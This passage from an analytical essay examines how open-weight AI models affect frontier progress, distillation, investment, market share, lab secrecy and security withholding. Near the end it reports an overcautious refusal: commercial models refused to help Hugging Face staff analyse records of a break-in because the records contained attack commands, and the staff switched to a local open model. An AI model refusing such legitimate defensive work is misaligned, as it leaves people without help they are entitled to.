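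Copying takes fewer resources than inventing, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1's release. But a follower still has to work out the details the leader hasn't published and train its own model. If the training takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they wouldn't have to do if copying gave them everything they needed.

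Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work when it released R1, by training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. One pass through those examples takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations for the 32-billion-parameter model, about 1/5,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1.

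The students did surprisingly well on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and somewhat less well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
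| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the 7-billion-parameter student nearly matched R1 on MATH, but the smaller students fell far behind on GPQA, which requires broader knowledge. Judged by MATH alone, distillation saves a follower more than 90 percent of the compute. No student beat its teacher on any of the three tests.

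Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make a follower several times as efficient across a broad range of skills, enough to narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it. Some of its evidence is indirect. Olmo 3, for instance, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only part of the method. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in ordinary use. Followers still need to do their own reinforcement learning.

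Distillation may also account for some of the "secret sauce" that Mertens and his colleagues measured. They rated Nvidia and Microsoft the most efficient of the ten companies they named, each about 60 times as efficient as small developers. Nvidia distilled Minitron from a larger model, and Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek ranked last, at 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, but the apparent error in V3's compute would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it was.

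In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. It alleged that MiniMax had collected at least 10 million exchanges. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed that each exchange contained around 10,000 tokens. That would total 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model. However, Anthropic competes with all three companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much their models improved.

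The dispute grew after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 that summer. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that within a week, the White House stepped up its own accusations of illicit distillation by Chinese companies and hinted at sanctions. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi judged that Moonshot had clearly distilled from Claude, but that this was "nothing close to the whole story". K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and its size explained many of its gains. He guessed that it was about six months behind.

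If the allegations are right, open models stay close to the frontier partly because their developers learn from better closed models that companies sell access to. A developer that relied on this would also slow down if the leading companies slowed down, or if they offered their best models only to customers they trusted.

### What have closed laboratories learned from open releases?

Epoch AI's essay is about competition, so it examines whether a method helps followers more than leaders. If a published method makes everyone twice as efficient, a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold, but the frontier moves forward because the leader's effective compute has doubled. Open research can therefore speed up progress at the frontier without changing the lag, provided that the leaders adopt methods they didn't have.

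In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that DeepSeek-V3 contained real engineering advances, including a better way to manage the key-value cache. He expected American labs to adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency gains they hadn't already discovered, and to use them to train better models for the same money. But he also argued that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, which implies that DeepSeek had saved the leading labs little time. Amodei was campaigning for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement.

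Mark Zuckerberg told investors the same month that DeepSeek had done some novel things that Meta hoped to use in its own systems. Meta later kept its first Muse Spark models closed, so methods it borrowed in 2025 could have ended up in a closed model. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, praised DeepSeek's work but said that it relied on known techniques and contained no new scientific advance. Mark Chen's comment that DeepSeek had rediscovered some of o1's core ideas also suggests that OpenAI had little to learn from that part of R1.

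None of these executives said how much time an open release had saved. They may understate the benefit, since a company gains nothing by telling customers that it copied a free competitor. OpenAI's use of FlashAttention and YaRN in gpt-oss is firmer evidence of borrowing than any of these remarks. Epoch AI also mentions hearsay that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

R1 did lead OpenAI to change one of its products. R1 powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full reasoning before answering, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. OpenAI had hidden most of o1's reasoning, partly to stop competitors from copying it. Less than two weeks after R1's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would show users much more of it because of R1. The change made OpenAI's chatbot easier to follow without making the underlying model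 more capable.

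## Does openness raise or lower investment in AI?

Companies buy chips to train frontier models because they expect to earn the money back. If openness changes their expected earnings, it also changes how much computing power they buy. Mertens and colleagues attributed most of the recent gains at the frontier to computing power, so a fall in investment could cancel the benefit of many shared ideas, and a rise could speed up progress more than the ideas do.

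### Why a company might spend less

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a company has too little reason to pay to develop a new idea if it can't keep the gains. Joseph Schumpeter had defended temporary monopolies on similar grounds twenty years earlier. Customers pay more while a monopoly lasts, but the prospect of monopoly profits leads companies to invest in better products.

Suppose a laboratory can spend $500 million on research that would put its next model ahead of every rival's, and the lead would bring in an extra $100 million a month until a rival caught up. If the laboratory keeps the method secret and rivals need eight months to catch up, it earns an extra $800 million, more than the research cost. If it publishes the method and they need only three months, it earns an extra $300 million and loses money on the research.

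A company can also lose profits when somebody else gives a product away. *Growth Effects Of Nonproprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2003) models an economy in which companies invent some goods for profit and philanthropists invent others for free. Each company has a monopoly on its own inventions, while the philanthropists' inventions sell at production cost. The philanthropists add inventions but crowd out commercial ones, so total innovation falls in the long run if companies cut back by more than the philanthropists contribute.

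*Growth Effects of Non-Proprietary Innovation*, an earlier version of Saint-Paul's paper, adds that the crowding-out is stronger if philanthropists sometimes produce their own version of something a company already sells. Many open-weight models fit this description, since they do roughly what a closed model already does. But Saint-Paul showed only that free innovation can reduce total innovation under some conditions, and he wrote long before anyone released a large language model. Also, most developers of open-weight models are companies with commercial motives rather than philanthropists.

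Distillation gives followers another advantage. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, by the researcher Yoav Artzi, argues that if the accusations against Chinese developers are right, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Those bills are large enough that Epoch AI considers research costs the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable.

### Why a company might invest and share anyway

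Bostrom thought that some incentives to innovate would survive even if every developer had to be open. Copying takes time, so the inventor still gets a head start. Original research also teaches a company's staff to understand and use what others publish.

A company can also profit from an idea it gives away if it owns something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom gave the example of a mining company that finds a way to reach difficult ore. It profits from its own deposits even if other mines copy the technique, though it would usually earn more by charging them for it. Similarly, a cloud company can give away a model and rent out the chips that run it.

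*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of openness to developers covered less than half of its short-term costs, so developers must have had longer-term reasons for it. The paper uses data from Hugging Face and a model in which developers choose how open to be, and application builders then choose whose AI to use. The estimate is inferred from what developers did, on the assumption that their choices made commercial sense, so it can't tell us whether their long-term bets will pay off.

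### Close rivals and the option of pausing

Competition from open models could raise investment even while it reduces profits. A laboratory whose customers are about to leave for a free model has more reason to pay for its next advance than one that is years ahead. But it will pay only if it expects the new lead to last long enough to recover the cost. In the earlier example, the $500 million is worth spending only if the lead lasts more than five months.

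Bostrom was more concerned about what a close race would do to safety. He imagined a developer that had finished a very powerful system but needed another six months to build and test a way to control it. A developer with a two-year lead could take the six months. A developer whose rivals were three months behind would have to let one of them overtake it, and that rival might be less careful. A developer in a close race would face the same problem if a safety measure made its system much slower or less capable.

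The risk grows with the number of developers near the frontier, because only one has to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each of ten developers independently had a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 65 percent. This also affects the pace of progress, because AI keeps advancing when no developer dares to pause.

It is less clear how much of this pressure comes from open models. Raschka put the best open-weight model about three months behind in December 2026, so a leader that stopped for six months might well lose its lead over open models. However, it would probably lose its lead over other closed laboratories first. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* notes that the gap between frontier models remains small. If closed rivals already deter a long pause, open models add little to the pressure.

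### Are open models taking closed developers' revenue?

If open models were starving frontier research of money, they should be taking a large share of what customers spend. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, looked for this in data from OpenRouter. Closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones, yet they handled 80 percent of the tokens. Their share of revenue was therefore about:

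(0.80 × 6) / (0.80 × 6 + 0.20 × 1) = 96%

Nagle and Yue also found many customers who paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. If all of them had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70 percent. They may have stayed because switching is inconvenient, or because benchmarks don't measure something they care about. But the data come from OpenRouter, which handles less than 1 percent of the market, and Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation.

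In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) also used OpenRouter data, and checked many of their findings against records from Microsoft's cloud service. They found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, but never handled more than 30 percent of the tokens. Three of the four economists had posts at Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to both kinds of model.

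Closed developers mostly kept a model's price at its launch level, and often charged about the same for its successor. So open competition hadn't forced obvious price cuts by the end of 2025, although closed developers might have charged more without it. The cost of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token had barely changed because they kept moving to better models. This demand for better models gives developers a strong reason to keep investing in the frontier.

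Open models' share of use grew quickly in 2026. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that they handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter by about the start of June. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, runs a similar service and also publishes spending figures:

| Source and period | Open models' share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
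| Nagle and Yue, OpenRouter, 2025 | 20% | Under 5% |
| Tunguz, OpenRouter, one week in mid-2026 | 69% | Not given |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |

According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Anthropic accounted for 65 percent of spending and 30 percent of tokens in July. Vercel calculated spending from list prices, so discounts could change the spending share.

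Almost all of the increase in open models' share of spending in July came from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. The price advantage of open models is therefore much smaller among the strongest models. Tunguz calculated that in July the median of the strongest open-weight models was only about 15 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest was about 90 percent cheaper.

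Vercel describes the demand for Kimi K3 as new because Moonshot's older models lost little traffic, but K3 could still have taken work from closed models. The four largest frontier laboratories' share of spending fell to 89 percent in July, after seven months at 93 percent or higher.

So far, closed developers have lost a larger share of usage than of revenue, and their revenue is still rising because the market is growing so fast. Silicon Continent reports that in 2026 Anthropic told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, up from $4.8 billion in the first quarter. Given that growth, severe crowding-out seems unlikely, though Anthropic might have earned and invested even more without open rivals.

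### DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's share price

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 gave investors a chance to react to a cheap, open rival. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. A month earlier, DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, at $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research, but it was tiny by the standards of American laboratories.

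The stock market didn't react strongly until Monday, 27 January, by which time DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent that day, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, more than any American company had ever lost in a day. Many investors seem to have concluded that AI would need fewer of Nvidia's chips than they had thought. By the second half of February, the share price had recovered most of the loss.

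It is hard to say how much of the fall was a reaction to openness. R1 was open, but it was also cheap, Chinese, and much better than most investors had expected. If DeepSeek had kept the weights private and sold access at the same price, investors might have been just as alarmed. But the published weights let outsiders run the model themselves and check that it was real, which made DeepSeek's claims harder to dismiss. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that bond yields moved in opposite directions around open and closed releases, but he had too little data to determine why.

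The companies that buy and sell AI chips argued that investors had drawn the wrong conclusion. Nvidia praised R1 and pointed out that running such models takes large numbers of its chips. Sam Altman welcomed the competition, promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward, and said that computing power mattered more than ever. OpenAI launched o3-mini four days after the crash, but Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini would arrive in about two weeks, so the launch is weak evidence that R1 sped up OpenAI's releases.

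Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that it was too early to say what DeepSeek meant for spending, though he still expected heavy investment to be an advantage. Dario Amodei argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend more on it because smarter models are so valuable to them. All of these executives had reasons to defend large budgets or chip sales.

R1 also encouraged other companies to share more. Baidu had been committed to closed models, but it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a motive, according to Epoch AI. Altman said he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source, and OpenAI released gpt-oss that August.

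### Do cheaper models lead people to spend more?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's CEO, responded to R1 by citing the *Jevons paradox*. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for them. If AI works the same way, cheap open models could increase total spending on computing.

This depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If it stays constant, then:

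spending after ÷ spending before = (price after ÷ price before)^(1 − ε)

Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of demand just above 1. At 1.1, a tenfold price cut would increase use about 12.6-fold but spending by only about 26 percent. At exactly 1, spending wouldn't change. They concluded that a Jevons effect had little scope in the short run.

Their best estimate of how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper is based on daily price differences between companies that host the same model. It may be too high, because some customers who respond to a price cut have only switched hosts. Over several years the response could be stronger, as companies build products that weren't worthwhile at the old price.

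The effect of a price cut on demand for chips also depends on why the price fell. If tokens become cheaper because they need less computation, people may use many more of them without needing many more chips. But if they become cheaper because nobody charges for the model itself, each token still needs as much computation, so 12.6 times as many tokens need about 12.6 times as many chips. Most of the money then goes to the hosts and their suppliers, and the developer that trained the model may get very little. Open models could therefore increase spending on chips that run AI while reducing the revenue that pays for training the next model.

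### What happened to capital spending?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta buy much of the world's AI computing power, and their investment rose enormously after R1. *Capital spending* covers buildings and equipment of every kind, including Amazon's warehouses, but data centres account for most of the recent growth:

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $250 billion | |
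| 2025 | About $410 billion | 64% |
| 2026, planned | $720–740 billion | 76–80% |

The 2025 figure comes from a Financial Times count, which Tom's Hardware reported alongside planned spending of about $725 billion for 2026. The 2026 range comes from *Follow the CAPEX* by Fitzgerald (2026), who tracks these companies' results. The figure in the first row follows from his calculation that their spending of $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 equalled 84 percent of the total for 2024.

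The investors who expected R1 to reduce spending on chips were wrong about the next two years. But the growth doesn't show that R1, or openness in general, caused companies to spend more. Capital spending at the four companies grew by more than half in 2024, before R1 existed. They had announced some of the large increases for 2025 before Nvidia's shares fell. Microsoft said on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year. On 24 January Zuckerberg announced that Meta would spend $60 to $65 billion in 2025, up from $39 billion the year before.

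OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, on 21 January, the day after R1's release. They almost certainly began planning a project of that size before the release.

The companies also had other reasons to spend. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, and Amazon's rose by 39 percent, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google said it could not meet all the demand for its data centres. Some of that demand may come from customers who run open models in the cloud, but the published figures don't count those customers separately. Developers of closed models were also competing with one another, and reasoning models had increased the computation needed to answer each question.

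Supply limits spending too. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. When a company can't get all the capacity it has ordered, a stronger motive to invest may only raise prices.

The totals can't show what the four companies would have spent if DeepSeek had sold R1 as a closed service. They might have spent less because they felt less threatened, or more because they expected higher profits.

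Investors may still hold back AI spending. Business Standard reports that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta all had negative cash flow in the third quarter, and that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day at the end of October. It attributes the fall to doubts about the returns on AI spending and to signs that Gemini is hurting Google's search business. If those doubts grow, cheaper open rivals could make it harder to raise money for the next generation of models, although Business Standard doesn't list them among the reasons for the fall.

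### Meta's changes of course

Meta has tried both open and closed development. In his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Zuckerberg explained why the company could afford to give Llama away. "Selling access to AI models isn't our business model," he wrote, so free models didn't cut into Meta's revenue or its ability to fund research the way they would for a closed developer. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology, as Meta had depended on Apple's phones, and expected outsiders to build tools that would make Llama better and cheaper to run.

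Meta still kept some control over Llama by requiring any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask for a special licence. This kept the largest rivals from simply adopting the model.

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. The following April, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Around the same time, as Epoch AI noted, Meta said it planned to offer open versions eventually. It released Muse Spark Open in October.

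Safety may well have been a real reason for keeping Muse Spark closed, but doing so also stops rivals from learning from Meta's expensive work. Releasing an open version six months later lets Meta keep the model to itself while it is new, then gain outside users and developers once secrecy is less valuable.

Meta's total spending doesn't follow these changes in policy. Fitzgerald reports that at the start of 2026, before launching the closed Muse Spark, Meta expected to spend $115 to $135 billion that year. By October, when it released the open version, it expected to spend $135 to $145 billion. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg apparently thought strong AI was worth the cost whether or not Meta gave the model away. This suggests that openness may have little effect on investment by a company with another large source of income. Anthropic and OpenAI depend much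 more on selling access to their models, so they would have far more to lose by releasing them.

### Nvidia's bet on open models

Nvidia has a more consistent reason to support openness, because it sells chips. It releases its Nemotron models with open weights and, for many of them, much of the training data. When it announced Nemotron 3 in December 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described open innovation as the foundation of AI progress. In its response to R1, Nvidia made the commercial argument that someone has to buy chips to run a model even if the weights are free.

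Open models may also help Nvidia keep its customers. Google trains Gemini on chips it designs and has begun selling those chips. Business Standard mentions reports that these sales could reach $75 billion in 2027. Amazon designs AI chips too. If a few such companies ran most of the world's AI, Nvidia would depend on buyers who were also trying to replace it. Thousands of smaller companies running open models are less likely to design their own chips.

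In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave the site open, The Next Web reported. The purchase gives Nvidia control of the main site where people find and download open models, and of the Transformers software library. Nvidia can use this control to make sure new models run well on its chips as soon as they are released.

Nvidia's purchase may make other chip makers more reluctant to contribute to Hugging Face's software. Yue and Nagle found that chip makers contributed more to PyTorch after Meta gave up sole control of it, whereas this purchase gives control to their strongest competitor. Nvidia could therefore put more money into open tools while other companies put in less.

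Nvidia could help fund open models. In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert writes that he expects the total value from open models to be larger than the value closed laboratories capture, but spread over many companies. A company that earns a small part of that total can't easily pay for a frontier training run, and has little reason to pay for one that would benefit all the others. Nvidia sells chips to so many of these companies that it can recover some of the cost of training. But models that are good enough for wide use would also sell chips, and Nvidia has less to gain from beating the closed laboratories that are among its biggest customers.

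## What happens to the pace when developers stop sharing?

If sharing speeds up AI progress, then progress should slow when developers share less. The leading laboratories have disclosed less and less about their best models since 2023, so there are now several years of results to test that prediction against.

### How the laboratories closed

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the model's scores on dozens of exams, including a theory test for sommeliers, but leaves out its size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. It did reveal that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, using a curve of this form:

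loss = *a* × *C*^*b* + *c*

Here *C* is training compute, and *c* is the loss that remains no matter how much compute a developer adds. OpenAI didn't give the values of *a*, *b* and *c*, and it rescaled the chart so that GPT-4's compute equalled 1. Rivals learned that a laboratory could forecast the result of a huge training run from small ones, but they didn't learn how large GPT-4's run had been.

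Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, because it would make no sense to give away something as powerful as AGI. Around the same time, Google told researchers to hold back AI papers until the company had used the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which cites the Washington Post. By the following February, top AI companies were telling employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing, according to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024). The companies still published many papers, but fewer explained how their most advanced models worked.

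In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules further. Researchers now needed several approvals, and papers on "strategic" generative AI work had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher from the same report who couldn't imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today. DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

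OpenAI's disclosures have shrunk too. GPT-3 had a long research paper, but *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) finds that the documentation for recent models is scattered across safety documents, launch posts and product pages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models were the least transparent, according to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026).

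Some companies now hold back whole models. In November 2026, Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

### Progress sped up anyway

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year from then until December 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes this as a 90 percent acceleration. The speedup is evidence against the strongest claim for openness, that frontier progress would stall if the leading companies stopped publishing. It is much weaker evidence about whether secrecy has slowed progress to a lesser degree.

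One problem is the timing. Epoch AI fitted its two trend lines to only 17 record-setting models, and its 90 percent interval for the turning point runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. That interval starts three days after GPT-4's launch and ends more than seven months before the reports of DeepMind's six-month embargo.

The speed-up also has a better explanation, the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, and a separate trend for reasoning models fit those three best. These models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The gains were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and so reward a model during training. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data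 from before reasoning models.

Several other things were happening at the same time. The largest technology companies were spending far more on data centres. Researchers kept moving between companies and taking ideas with them. Chinese laboratories published more as American ones published less. DeepSeek described GRPO and multi-head latent attention in 2024, and other Chinese companies became more open after it released R1. The amount of useful published research may therefore not have fallen. Laboratories could also still use papers from before 2023, so some of the effects of secrecy may not have appeared yet.

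A simple calculation shows how easily these changes could hide a large effect. The pace rose by a factor of about 1.85. If secrecy reduced it by 20 percent, everything else must have raised it by:

1.85 / 0.8 ≈ 2.3

Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1, which is too wide to show whether secrecy reduced the pace by a fifth or not at all.

People inside the laboratories disagree about whether secrecy slows progress. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Hassabis named the retreat from open research, along with shortages of memory chips, as a limit on how fast AI could advance. In his quoted remarks he was milder, calling the loss of openness understandable but "a shame". Staff at other top laboratories usually told Albergotti that secrecy made no difference, because people changed jobs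 so often that companies might as well publish. Hassabis has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much a policy his own company follows slows progress, but neither he nor the other staff gave a numerical estimate of the effect.

### What would be stronger evidence?

A better test could follow Heidi Williams's gene study, which compared restricted genes with open ones over the same years, so a general boom in genetics would have affected both. A similar study of AI would compare techniques that laboratories stopped publishing with techniques they kept sharing, and measure how much compute each saved. If progress slowed only for the secret techniques, and at different times as different companies stopped publishing, higher spending would be unlikely to explain the slowdown.

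The MIT study by Mertens and colleagues contains a faint hint of such a slowdown. The shared progress they measured had levelled off by the last period they studied, as one would expect if useful knowledge had stopped circulating, but their estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter.

Comparing companies is harder. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro and struggled to keep its top researchers. Laboratories once used the freedom to publish to recruit researchers, so stricter publication rules might have contributed. But three engineers blamed the delays on DeepMind's failure to prioritise AI coding, and many staff objected to the company's defence work.

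Secrecy also makes the pace harder to measure. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

### How long does a secret last?

Keeping a method secret delays rivals only a little if they soon rediscover it. At the end of November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Outsiders knew the general design, including its use of attention, but not the exact architecture or the training methods. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, and published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its paper.

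RoseTTAFold did not fully catch up with AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI puts its average accuracy in the contest's main comparison at 80.3 percent, against 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2, although RoseTTAFold may have used only half as much training compute. DeepMind then published its method, so nobody knows how long the academics would have needed to close the remaining gap.

OpenAI's o1 had a shorter lead. These are the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's data:

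| Reasoning model | Release | Days after o1-preview | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 135.2 |
| OpenAI o1 | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 142.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.3 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January version | 21 January 2025 | 131 | 135.9 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.6 |

All three rivals scored higher than o1-preview within six months, although the margins of error overlap. None matched the full o1 in that time, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in April.

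The public dates don't show exactly how long the secret lasted. OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before it announced the model, which would make its real lead longer. But Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic method within two weeks of the announcement. There is also a selection problem, since AlphaFold 2 and o1 are famous partly because others followed them, and a method that nobody has copied may never become public.

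Even a short delay in publishing can slow progress if each advance depends on the last. Suppose every advance takes a year and builds on one that another company has just made. A six-month embargo lengthens each step from 12 months to 18, so the pace falls by a third. If the companies' advances don't depend on one another, readers learn of each advance six months late, but the pace doesn't change.

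### Why it helps to know that something works

Epoch AI writes of "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's success persuades others that they can do the same. The term refers to Roger Bannister, who ran the first mile in under four minutes in May 1954. Another runner did it the following month.

A laboratory can prompt rivals to pursue a training method just by showing that it works, even if no technical details leak. Suppose a new method would cost $100 million to develop and bring in $400 million if it worked. A rival that gives it a 10 percent chance would expect $40 million in revenue, less than the cost, so it spends the money on something else. After seeing a working version, the rival might raise its estimate to 60 percent. It would then expect $240 million, so it puts its best people on the problem and knows not to give up after the first few failures.

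To keep this information from competitors, a company has to hide the result as well as the method. That is hard for a business that needs customers and investors, and even unreleased models attract attention. Інше ТВ reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Competitors can learn from that announcement that such results may be within reach, even without access to the model.

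Leaks of this kind are valuable but have limits. Epoch AI cites a study of companies in general, which found that a company's market value rose by 2 to 3 percent when others working on similar technology increased their research by 10 percent. Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers could make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power.

### Who has to wait when a developer withholds weights?

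Developers and governments can also withhold models to keep them from dangerous users. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models that choice for a laboratory that has already built a system useful for both attack and defence, such as one that finds security flaws.

The model has three groups of users. If the laboratory keeps the model's weights private, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, could steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available. Defenders, including the many small organisations and volunteers who maintain software, can also look for substitutes but often have fewer ways to get them.

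Commey assumes that each group has a constant rate λ of finding an adequate substitute, independently of the others. Its chance of having one after *t* years is:

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

In his example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of withholding, attackers have a 61 percent chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50 percent chance. Immediate release would give both groups access, raising the attackers' chance by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. Withholding delays defenders more than attackers whenever attackers find substitutes faster. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the result reverses, and release adds 82 percentage points for attackers but only 22 for defenders.

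None of this proves that release is better. Opportunistic attackers gain the most from it because they had almost no other route, and nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. One compromise is to give selected defenders a head start. Anthropic did this in April 2026 when it limited its Mythos model to partner companies, so that they could find their own security flaws before hackers did, as iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики* explains. If defenders deploy their fixes at a rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that they finish before attackers find a substitute and before public release is:

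μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's standard values, including a defender speed (μ) of 2.5, a one-year head start succeeds about 70 percent of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and a longer head start hardly helps.

Commey also ranked four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with built-in safeguards came first in 44 percent of them, release after a head start for defenders in 31 percent, permanent closed access in 18 percent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. He chose the inputs for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities. When he allowed a wider range of values, closed access came first almost as often as safeguarded open weights.

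A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how restrictions can get in defenders' way. The company's staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Safeguards on hosted models caused the problem, and it was easy to get around because open weights were available. Nobody ran a comparison to measure the delay.

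Commey's model is about security, but a similar argument applies to the speed of research. A rival frontier laboratory has its own chips and strong models, and sometimes former employees of the leading developer. A university usually has none of these, so it loses more when a developer stops releasing weights.

### Banning open weights or restricting research

A ban on releasing weights would mainly slow followers. The leading closed laboratories would keep their own models, while companies that build on other people's weights would have to train from scratch or pay for access. The leading laboratories would still lose whatever outsiders would have discovered by working on open models. YaRN came from such work, but similar cases seem to be rare.

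American lawmakers have repeatedly proposed allowing open release of frontier models only if they are judged low-risk in a licensing process, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Some proposals would make even downloading an unlicensed model a crime. A ban in one country wouldn't stop releases elsewhere, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Commey notes that American controls on chip exports can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights it has already trained.

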